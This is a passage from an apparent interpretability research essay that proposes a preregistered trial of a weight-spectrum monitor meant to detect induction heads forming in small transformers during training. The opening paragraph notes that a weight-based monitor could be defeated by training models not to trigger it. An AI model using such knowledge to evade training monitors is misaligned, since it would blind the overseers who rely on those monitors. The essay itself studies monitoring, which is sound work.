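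More general signals avoid this problem, but they don't show what is forming. The tests so far are also discouraging. Li couldn't identify the future previous-token head from its spectrum, the Fourier measure gave false alarms in networks that never generalised, and the gap in the update spectrum has been tested against few controls with matching weight decay. Developers could also defeat a weight-based monitor by training models not to trigger it, since Li's small models formed the induction circuit even when a penalty suppressed its usual signature.

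A more realistic use of weights is to choose which heads to investigate. Sixty false alarms in a run may be acceptable if each one only prompts researchers to examine a head's attention patterns and ablate it, but even one could be too many if it pauses training. Researchers would still need data to interpret the heads, so weights alone would not be enough, but they would not have to guess the behaviour in advance.

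### A preregistered trial

Induction heads are a good test case because researchers can tell when they form and prevent them from forming. A trial could use the two-layer, 50-million-parameter model from Aoyama and colleagues, with a batch size of 16 and a context of 64 tokens. The short context helps because almost every long text contains a repeated pair of tokens. Induction heads should start to form around step 20,000, so measuring the weight spectra every 100 steps would give a detailed record of the training before that point.

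| Group | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development, half with induction prevented | 20 | choose the measure, threshold and alarm rule |
| Ordinary text | 20 | measure detection and lead time |
| Ordinary text, batch size of 64 | 20 | check that the alarm moves with the circuit |
| Few repeated pairs | 60 | count false alarms |
| Ordinary text, circuit blocked | 60 | count false alarms with the data unchanged |

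Before starting the last four groups, the researchers would publish the exact measure, the alarm rule and the definition of onset. The monitor would use only past and current weights, and it would record each alarm with a predicted date and the heads predicted to be involved. A separate team would score the heads for prefix matching without seeing the alarms.

One control group prevents induction by changing the data, and the other by changing the architecture. In the first, only 30 per cent of the text chunks would contain a repeated pair. Aoyama and colleagues saw no induction heads at that level but did see them at 40 per cent, so the data wouldn't have to be very unusual. The other group would keep ordinary text but compute the second layer's queries and keys only from each position's own token and position, so no key could carry information about the preceding token. If the signal were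 absent in both groups, its absence would be much harder to explain as a side effect of either change. The scoring team would still have to confirm that no induction heads had formed in some other way.

With no false alarms in 60 control runs, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 5 per cent per run. With none in 10 runs, the same upper limit would be 26 per cent. Each control group needs its own count, because a signal might be specific in one group but not in the other.

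According to the formula, changing the batch size to 64 should move the onset to about step 9,600. Both groups would have the same number of learning-rate warm-up steps, to separate the effects of warm-up from those of induction.

The monitor would have to raise its alarm at least 500 steps before onset in, say, 18 of the 20 ordinary runs. It would also have to predict the onset of each run more accurately than the average onset in the development runs, which would typically be wrong by about 15 per cent, or 3,000 steps. The researchers should make the same comparison with the training loss, the weight norm and a low threshold on the prefix-matching score. If a slight rise in prefix matching gave an equally early warning, the spectrum would add nothing for this circuit.

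If each run stopped at step 40,000, all 180 runs together would use about a thousandth of the compute it took to train Pythia-1B. If the signal worked, researchers would then need to test it in larger models with rotary position embeddings, because Li found that a previous-token head's signature depends on how the model encodes position. The *PolyPythias* runs have enough seeds for this test but no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so researchers would have to repeat the first few thousand steps and save the weights more often.
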